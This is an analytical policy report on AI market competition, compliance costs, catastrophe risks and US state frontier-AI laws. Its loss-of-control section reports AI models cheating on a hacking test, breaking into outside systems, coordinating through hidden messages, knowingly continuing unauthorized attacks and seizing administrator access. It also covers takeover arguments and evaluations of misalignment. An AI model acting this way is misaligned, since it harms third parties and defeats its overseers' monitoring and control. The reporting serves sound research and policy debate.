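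Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. OpenAI had spent more than $100 million on GPT-4, a weaker model. V3 scored within two points of OpenAI's newer GPT-4o on a composite of benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Critics object that the $5 million figure leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that others can now repeat the result for about $5 million. An estimate by the research group Epoch AI gives their argument some support. It found that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final training runs of released models. A competitor that learns which experiments worked can avoid much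 of the other spending.

But a price that halves every eight months falls only about 40% in six. A challenger that wants to stay six months behind must find the rest of its savings elsewhere, by copying methods or accepting a somewhat weaker model. The leaders' budgets are also growing quickly. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

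This also weakens their point that newcomers have entered the market before. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the transformer, which is the design behind modern language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it. A newcomer today would face far higher costs.

Goldstein and Salib argue that a lab can compete without data from many users, because labs now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning on problems that engineers build. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Too much training on users' preferences can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib concede that user data could matter again if models start learning jobs that can't be simulated, such as an electrician's. Interconnects' *My bets on open models,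 mid-2026* (2026) points to a more immediate advantage for closed labs, which may be able to run reinforcement learning directly on feedback from their users. An open-weight developer whose customers run the model on their own machines may never receive that feedback.

The last premise is that all models are interchangeable, so the cheapest supplier would take the whole market. Goldstein and Salib point out that some people prefer Claude's manner while others prefer ChatGPT's, and that a customer may pay for both. This makes a single winner less likely, but the market could still consist of only three or four companies.

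### The market in late 2026

Goldstein and Salib count roughly four companies at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) shows a similar group at the top and close competition just below. In a September 1 ranking of models, the first four were closed and the next four were open-weight. The best open model trailed the leader by three points and cost 60% as much.

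*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap in time by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each major open-weight model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a US buyer who can't use Chinese models has a much weaker alternative to the leading labs.

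Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own capabilities index. In cybersecurity, open models trail by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably a better guide to ordinary use. All these comparisons leave out models that the leading labs have not released.

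A frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's, according to the Epoch AI estimates that Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*. They count the cost of hardware only for the share of its life that the run uses up. A company that wants to train one model after another needs far more money. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and made roughly $800 billion in computing commitments.

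Much of that money goes to a few suppliers. Anthropic's draft filing listed commitments of $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's cloud and more than $160 billion for Google-designed chips from Broadcom (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Google sells Anthropic the computing it needs to compete with Google's own Gemini. Three providers control two-thirds of the cloud market (Ramzanali 2025, *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*). Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their main argument, but agree in a footnote that both look considerably more concentrated than the market for models. Even if the labs compete fiercely, their suppliers could keep much of the profit, with or without safety rules for models.

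### Training costs against compliance costs

The relative burden of a safety rule depends on which cost of competing it is compared with. The table uses two illustrative compliance costs: the $5 million audit from earlier and a much heavier one of $100 million.

| Spending | Amount | $5 million adds | $100 million adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run of DeepSeek V3 | About $5 million | 100% | 2,000% |
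| Training of GPT-4 | Over $100 million | Under 5% | Under 100% |
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | About $500 million | 1% | 20% |
| OpenAI's research and development compute, 2024 | About $5 billion | 0.1% | 2% |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, late 2026, annual rate | Close to $40 billion | 0.01% | 0.25% |

Published research suggests that compliance costs are at the low end for companies that train frontier models. Trebbi and colleagues found that American firms spend between 1.34% and 3.33% of their payroll on regulatory work. Epoch AI estimates that research staff make up 29% to 49% of the cost of developing a frontier model. Multiplying the two gives a compliance cost of between 0.4% and 1.6% of development cost. This estimate is rough because it averages across all kinds of ordinary regulation, and a law requiring months of specialist testing could cost more.

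A company that can afford to train at the frontier can therefore afford most conceivable paperwork. The danger is to developers with much smaller budgets, since a sum that is minor for Anthropic would double the cost of DeepSeek's final run. In Goldstein and Salib's account, cheap followers keep the market competitive. A rule that covered every developer could destroy that competition, which an exemption for these followers would preserve. Time may matter more than money, since a two-month wait before release would have nearly doubled Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag.

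### Does existing concentration excuse a rule?

In a 2026 exchange with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei defended regulation by arguing that the scaling laws push AI toward concentrated power whether or not governments regulate it. He added that open-weight models help only a little, because the advantage then passes to whoever owns the most chips. He argued that fair institutions can spread power more widely, much as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

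Goldstein and Salib draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same scaling laws. They stress that a follower with much less computing power gets almost the same performance, while Amodei stresses that the best performance requires enormous amounts of it. Who is right depends on how much the extra performance is worth. It may be worth nothing for summarizing a memo, but a bank that wants to find security flaws in its software before criminals do may pay a great deal for it. Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, when cheaper open models were only months behind, suggests that many customers do pay for the lead. But its adjusted operating margin was 11%, which doesn't suggest monopoly power.

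Amodei runs one of the companies that benefit from the concentration he describes, though his description may still be right. One problem with using it to defend safety rules is that an added barrier does the most damage in a market that is already concentrated. If a rule drives out one of 20 equal firms, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration rises from 500 to 526. If it drives out one of four, the index rises from 2,500 to 3,333. Salop and Scheffman's theory also suggests that existing concentration could make the problem worse, because firms can profit from a cost that hits them all equally only when something already keeps newcomers out, and expensive computing could do that.

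Both arguments can be right, because high computing costs would concentrate the market without any rule, and a badly designed rule could concentrate it further. Amodei answers that the rules Anthropic supports slow the leaders and spare smaller competitors. If they do, the objection that safety rules entrench the largest companies is much weaker, because the rules add no barrier for a smaller firm that might have joined the leaders.

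### Remedies for the market itself

Ramzanali and Lenhart propose regulating the markets that AI companies depend on. These companies train their models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, run them on rented cloud infrastructure, and reach customers through search engines, browsers and app stores. Ramzanali and Lenhart call the lack of rules suited to these markets "regulatory debt", comparing it to shortcuts in old software that make every new feature harder to build. They write that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary but will be "wholly incomplete".

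They want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and transparency, promote competition and protect data. They are wary of leaving the job to an industry body like the one that oversees stockbrokers, which several AI executives have praised as a model. The stockbrokers' body works only because Congress passed securities laws and a government agency supervises it.

Goldstein and Salib would not intervene in the AI market for now. They cite the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that innovation is strongest when companies face enough competition to push them but can still profit from a breakthrough. A lab that leads for six months before cheaper competitors catch up may be close to that balance. They object most strongly to treating AI like a utility, with one dominant company and a government that sets its prices and quality. They object less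 to measures that add competitors, though they doubt that public money would achieve much in an industry that already has so much private investment.

An agency like the one Ramzanali and Lenhart want would have power over competition, so it could shut out newcomers, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did. Congress could prevent this by barring the agency from rejecting a company because the market already has enough competitors.

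## Which AI catastrophe risks are demonstrated, and which are still speculative?

Lawmakers need a real danger to justify putting a burden on companies that challenge the largest AI developers. The dangers they cite most often are cyberattack, bioterror and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and nobody can stop them. Each involves several steps between a capable model and mass deaths or wrecked infrastructure. Researchers have watched models complete some of these steps, but others have only been forecast.

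### Cyberattack

An attacker must first find a weakness in software and work out how to exploit it, then move through a whole network, often while its owners fight back. The attack becomes a catastrophe only if the network controls something many people depend on, such as a power grid, and the damage lasts long enough to kill people or cost billions.

Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. Over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published the claim, so it withheld their details. Outsiders had to judge the claim from the remaining flaws, less than 1% of the total.

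The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measured the second step. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. No earlier model had finished, and two years before, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. But the network was small and weakly defended, nobody was watching for intruders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

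In a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the machinery. A later version completed that simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched the original Mythos Preview in the company network simulation. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI concluded that hacking ability increasingly comes as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

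AISI then built harder networks, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has many standard protections, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both OpenAI models had broken in without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

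Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could get them to do.
- Automated security software was running, but no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, roughly as if an attacker already had a foothold inside.
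- Some Windows protections were off, and the network was smaller and simpler than those of most companies.

Other test conditions may have understated the models' abilities. The models had no internet access, and a larger budget or a skilled human partner might have improved their results. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so the test is mainly evidence of what they can do alone. Some news coverage claimed that a model had done in five hours what took people five months. As Thesis9 points out, people spent those five months building the network, so the comparison is meaningless.

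OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its own scale. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, it said only that it could not rule out that level. OpenAI applies the rating to a model that can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal, or that can produce working attacks on many hardened critical systems without human help. Zero Energy is evidence for the first ability, but the evidence for the second is weaker. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the top "Elite" category.

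In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal hacking test broke into the network of a real company, Hugging Face. They used leaked passwords and previously unknown flaws to get in, and took full control of at least one server. They copied a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the intrusion.

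The models were running under reduced safeguards, and OpenAI concluded in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behavior as unsafe. This offers some reassurance to OpenAI's customers, but less about a stolen model or an open-weight model whose users can remove the guardrails. OpenAI expects many models from outside the company, including open ones, to reach comparable ability soon.

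AI has also found weaknesses that human experts had not made public. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on two cryptographic methods, though neither attack affected a system in use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both brought forward their own move to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

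Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the companies' statement as a strong sign that encryption is not about to collapse. The companies are withholding their methods, so the public can't judge how far the findings are from a usable attack. The findings do suggest that AI models can contribute more than speed, because these weaknesses had always existed.

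Criminals have so far used AI mostly to work faster. In September 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that AI would help attackers more than defenders, but nobody had yet seen attacks rise to match the record number of software patches (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). By November, the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and one of the tools was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC said that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that basic security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

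Nobody has yet reported an AI-assisted attack that killed many people or shut down a country's power. NCSC's *Cyber chief* forecasts in its headline AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. An attack on infrastructure is not necessarily a catastrophe, because engineers often restore service within hours.

### Bioterror

A would-be bioterrorist must have a workable plan, obtain the right materials, carry out delicate laboratory work, produce enough of a dangerous agent, and release it so that it spreads. Failure at any stage ends the attempt. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed.

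Most evidence about AI concerns the knowledge needed for the plan. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about laboratory problems. The best model in its original 2025 evaluation outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialties.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, help people with little biology experience solve biology problems. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several LLMs. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four task sets with an expert comparison.

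The samples were small. Ten people without a science background did the written tasks, alternately with and without LLMs, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the programming tasks. Still, an effect this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question while novices had ample time. Nearly 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

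A model's high score on an exam doesn't establish that it would help someone make a weapon. An expert has already framed the exam's problems, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, LLMs working alone often did better than novices using them. Exams also don't test the physical skills that people learn by practice, which scientists call tacit knowledge.

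Another reason for caution is that small gains at every step of a project can matter more than a large gain at one step. Suppose a project has ten steps and a novice has an 80% chance of completing each one, independently of the others. The chance of finishing is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A model that makes one step certain raises that chance to only 13%, while a model that raises every step from 80% to 90% raises it to 35%.

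Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs help novices do biology in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. The LLMs were the leading models of mid-2025, without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biology questions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

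The main result was not statistically significant. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without (6.6%). The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). So few people succeeded that the trial can't rule out either a large drop in novices' chances or a doubling.

Other measures leaned toward a modest benefit:

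| Measure | With LLMs | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance among all participants but met it among those who attended regularly. LLM users also led at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with no benefit.

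The participants' chat records help explain the gap between exam scores and laboratory results. LLM users ordered their first materials sooner, but the models often gave them wrong information, so they ordered the correct materials at about the same rate as the group without LLMs. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the study, LLM users became less confident that the models were helping, while people without LLMs became more convinced that they were missing out.

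The labs' own evaluations have mostly covered planning. In Anthropic's trials, novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials showed notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. But earlier uplift studies often had only 8 to 10 participants, and a convincing written plan can still fail in the laboratory. In 2024, researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with LLMs and those written without them.

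The studies demonstrate uplift in knowledge but leave uplift in laboratory work unproven. The null result is weak evidence about later models, because Hong and colleagues' trial ended in August 2025 and AI companies have since released much stronger ones. A better model might make fewer of the errors that held the novices back, but they would still have to do the physical work themselves. There is no public example of AI being involved in the last stages, mass production and release.

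### Loss of control

Loss of control begins when a model pursues something its developers did not intend. The model must then get past their monitoring, gain resources outside their reach, such as computers and passwords, and keep those resources when people try to shut it down. To cause a catastrophe, it must also gain enough power to kill large numbers of people or overrule human decisions.

The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence for the early steps. According to OpenAI, it began when models cheated on a hacking test of 898 tasks, 198 of which none of the company's models had ever solved. The models searched for the answers elsewhere, including on other companies' systems. Copies that were supposed to work alone left messages for one another in a shared software tool and began to divide up the work. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorized, then carried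 on. Many already had the answer that the test required, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

The first message had appeared on May 12, during training. Later that month, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and some of the messages, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't grasp their significance. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the later activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. By then, the models had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

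A skeptic can fairly describe this as a security failure during a test, with the safeguards turned down and a faulty barrier around the models. The agents were disorganized and got in each other's way, and OpenAI stopped them once it understood what was happening. But some had also moved on from their assigned tasks to gathering passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Theorists of AI risk have long predicted this behavior, reasoning that resources help with almost any goal.

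Martin reported in September that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI's, had reached real-world systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

Evidence about the later steps is thinner. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks how well models do on simplified tests of copying themselves to other computers. These tests can show that the skill is improving, but not that a model would survive a determined effort to remove it.

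In October 2026, the research group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on the company's safeguards and on how the models had been trained to behave. It also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. METR based its review on Anthropic's evidence, including examples omitted from the public version of the report. If METR's judgment depends on the models' limits, it becomes less reassuring with each more capable release.

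Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI models on human feedback, is more alarmed. In a lecture in Toronto in November 2026, which Forbes Australia reported, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". His forecast rests on the argument that developers reward models for high scores, so the models learn to get them by any means available, including deceiving the people who grade them. As the models become more capable, taking control from those people could become the most effective way to get high scores.

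The Hugging Face incident supports the first part of Christiano's argument, since OpenAI found that training had reinforced increasingly elaborate cheating. It offers much less support for the last part, because although the agents went to great lengths to pass a test, nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they were trying to disempower anyone. A respected researcher's forecast is a reason to look for more evidence, but it can't replace a record of models resisting shutdown in the real world.

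### The marginal-risk objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are among the best-known critics of arguments from AI catastrophe. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which they wrote with other researchers, argues that analysts should measure marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking tools, minus whatever existing defenses would stop. The paper reviews research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattack and bioterror, and finds that most of it had not made this comparison.

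Evidence from biology supports the objection. In Hong and colleagues' trial, five novices completed the core sequence using only the internet, compared with four who used LLMs. A study without the internet-only group might have attributed all four of those successes to the LLMs. In cybersecurity, the NCSC's observation that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses also supports the objection. If basic precautions would stop nearly all of these attacks, spending money on them may prevent more harm than restricting models would.

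Narayanan and Kapoor take the argument further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They would put defenses where the harm happens, for example by fixing vulnerable software and screening orders for dangerous genetic material, because such defenses work whether or not the attacker used AI. They consider catastrophic misalignment the most speculative risk. Nobody has measurements for calculating the chance of an AI takeover comparable to those astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that companies would give a system control of anything important before it had proved reliable in less important work.

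The cyber evidence of 2026 puts pressure on this case in two places. One is cost. Expected harm can be written as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

If 1,000 criminals attempt an attack and 1% succeed, there are 10 successful attacks. If an AI tool is no better than a human hacker but so cheap that 5,000 criminals try, the success rate stays at 1% but the number of successful attacks rises to 50. A study that measured only each attacker's chance of success would find no uplift. The NCSC describes something close to this. It sees no new methods, but says the AI tools work faster, search more thoroughly and cost little to run.

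The other is the claim that companies will test a system before trusting it, but the harm to Hugging Face happened during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better isolation would have prevented it, and OpenAI has since tightened its test isolation. That answer would be a reason to regulate how labs secure their tests, though not to restrict what they release.

A model's marginal risk also depends on the baseline it is compared with. If each new model makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the last, every release looks harmless next to its predecessor, but after ten releases the chance of success is 2.6 times the original. A fair measure of marginal risk would compare a model with the tools people had before any of these models existed, as well as with its latest rival. But if a dangerous capability is already freely available, restricting one more model that has it achieves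 little.

### From 2023 to December 2026

| Step toward catastrophe | 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyber:** find and exploit unknown flaws in major software | Not observed | Observed |
| Break into a whole network without human help | Not observed | Observed in tests and at Hugging Face |
| Cause mass deaths or a lasting failure of infrastructure | Not observed | Not observed |
| **Biology:** help novices with expert-level questions | Little evidence | Observed |
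| Help novices with laboratory work | Untested | Unproven, with signs of a modest benefit |
| Help someone make and release a weapon | Not observed | Not observed |
| **Loss of control:** cheat to earn a reward | Observed in simple systems | Observed in frontier models |
| Escape containment and attack outsiders | Not observed | Observed under reduced safeguards |
| Withstand a shutdown or take power | Not observed | Not observed |

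In 2023 critics could fairly call all three catastrophes speculative. Models had long cheated at games, but the rest of the case for loss of control was theoretical. The best models were poor at hacking, and nobody had run a large trial to test whether they helped novices with laboratory work.

As of December 2026, AI systems have been shown to break into computer networks and to attack targets nobody gave them. A cyberattack with mass casualties is still speculative, though the evidence has quickly moved closer to the forecast. The danger that a novice will build a biological weapon with AI's help is also speculative, in the sense of unproven. The only large laboratory trial described here tested models that are now well over a year old, so it gives little assurance that the danger is improbable. An AI takeover remains the most speculative of the three, because only arguments support its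 decisive steps.

The case for a binding rule therefore depends on which harm the rule addresses. Lawmakers who require labs to contain and monitor the models they test are responding to something that has already happened. Restricting a model's release because it might help a novice make a virus, or might one day seize power, means acting on a forecast. That can be reasonable when the possible harm is enormous, but because the harm is uncertain, lawmakers have more reason to consider how the restriction would harm companies trying to compete with the largest ones.

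## Which companies do US laws and bills cover?

Supporters of safety rules answer the charge of entrenchment by saying that a law can apply only to the largest developers, and that a rule can't protect OpenAI from a start-up that is exempt from it. Amodei made this case in August 2026, citing two California measures, SB 53 and SB 1047, which he said "completely exempt" any company below a certain level of revenue or training cost. Whether they do depends on how each measure defines the companies it covers.

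### Four state measures

SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had no revenue test, so a start-up with no customers would have had the same duties as Google if it had trained a big enough model. According to the copy of the bill in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024), it covered a model if training took more than 10^26 FLOP and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered a company that spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model (training it further on new data).

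Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer" and has a few duties. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030.

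New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined a large developer by its spending on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026 (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amendment replaced this spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90% (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

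Illinois adopted the same thresholds but required the audits that California had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill had passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

The details of the two newer laws come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

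| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed September 2024 | Enacted September 2025 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Compute threshold | Over 10^26 FLOP, or at least 3 × 10^25 to fine-tune a covered model | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
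| Financial test | Computing cost over $100 million, or over $10 million for fine-tuning | Revenue over $500 million for full duties | Revenue over $500 million for full duties | Revenue over $500 million for full duties |
| Duties of every covered developer | Safety protocol, means of full shutdown, risk assessment, yearly audit, no release if the risk is unreasonable | Short report on each new model, no misleading claims about catastrophic risk, protection for whistleblowers | Short report on each new model, no misleading claims about catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 |
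| Extra duties of large developers | None | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments | Same as SB 53, plus register with the state and share the regulator's costs | Same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |

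The three enacted laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, since developers release frontier models nationwide, including in those states. In practice, a company that operates nationwide would prepare for the strictest version of each requirement, such as the 72-hour deadline and the Illinois audit.

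The way New York and Illinois divide regulatory costs could still favor the largest companies. Large developers in both states must pay "pro rata" shares of the regulator's costs, but neither law specifies what the shares are proportional to. If each company pays the same amount, a firm that has just passed $500 million in revenue will pay as much as Google. Basing the shares on revenue would avoid this.

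### Does SB 53 completely exempt smaller companies?

Amodei's statement about SB 53 is not quite right. A company with less than $500 million in revenue still has duties if it has trained a model above the compute threshold. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it must:

- publish a short report with each new model, covering basic facts such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions;
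- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk;
- let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation, and tell them about that right.

These duties are light. A model card, the technical summary that labs commonly publish with a new model, counts as the report if it contains the required facts. The statute's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so the attorney general can't use them against a smaller company that ignores its duties. An employee who suffers retaliation can still sue.

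A company whose models all fall below the compute threshold has no duties under SB 53, whatever its revenue. Most AI start-ups are in this position because few can afford such a large training run. New York's law also excludes companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

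Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. The laws count the original training toward the new model's total, so the result is a frontier model. But California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, and the start-up has contributed only about half a percent of the total. It appears to be exempt, which matters to challengers that can't afford to train a model from scratch.

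Amodei's statement is accurate for developers under SB 1047, which placed no duties on a company whose models cost too little to train. But he writes that SB 1047's threshold was lower than SB 53's $500 million, when the two measure different things. SB 53's threshold is a company's yearly revenue, while SB 1047's $100 million is the cost of computing for a single model. A start-up spending investors' money can pass $100 million in computing costs years before its yearly revenue reaches $500 million.

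### Four invented developers

This table shows how these tests would apply to four invented developers. The figures assume that 10^26 FLOP costs about $90 million.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Largest model | Computing cost | Duties under SB 1047 | Duties under the three enacted laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant | $20 billion | 10^27 FLOP | $900 million | Full | Full |
| Start-up with a very large model | $20 million | 2 × 10^26 FLOP | $180 million | Full | Light |
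| Mid-sized firm | $900 million | 9 × 10^25 FLOP | $80 million | None | None |
| Specialized biology lab | $5 million | 10^24 FLOP | $1 million | None | None |

The start-up gains most from the change of approach after 2024. SB 1047 would have required it to have a yearly audit, and a first serious violation could have cost it 10% of its computing bill, or $18 million, which is nearly a year's revenue. The giant's maximum penalty would have been $90 million, less than half a percent of its revenue. Under the enacted laws, the start-up writes a short report and can't be fined for getting it wrong.

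This leniency can delay the rules for a fast-growing company. The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a start-up whose revenue jumps to $2 billion in 2028 remains a small developer until January 2029, and Illinois then gives it another 90 days before the audit requirement begins. In the meantime, it could have one of the most capable models in the world and no legal duty to publish a safety framework.

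The mid-sized firm has 45 times the start-up's revenue but no duties. With better training methods, its model could be as capable as the start-up's. If the firm uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP to improve the model, the total passes 10^26. Because its revenue is already above $500 million, it then goes straight from no duties to full duties. This gives it a reason to stop just below 10^26 FLOP or to dispute how the state counts compute.

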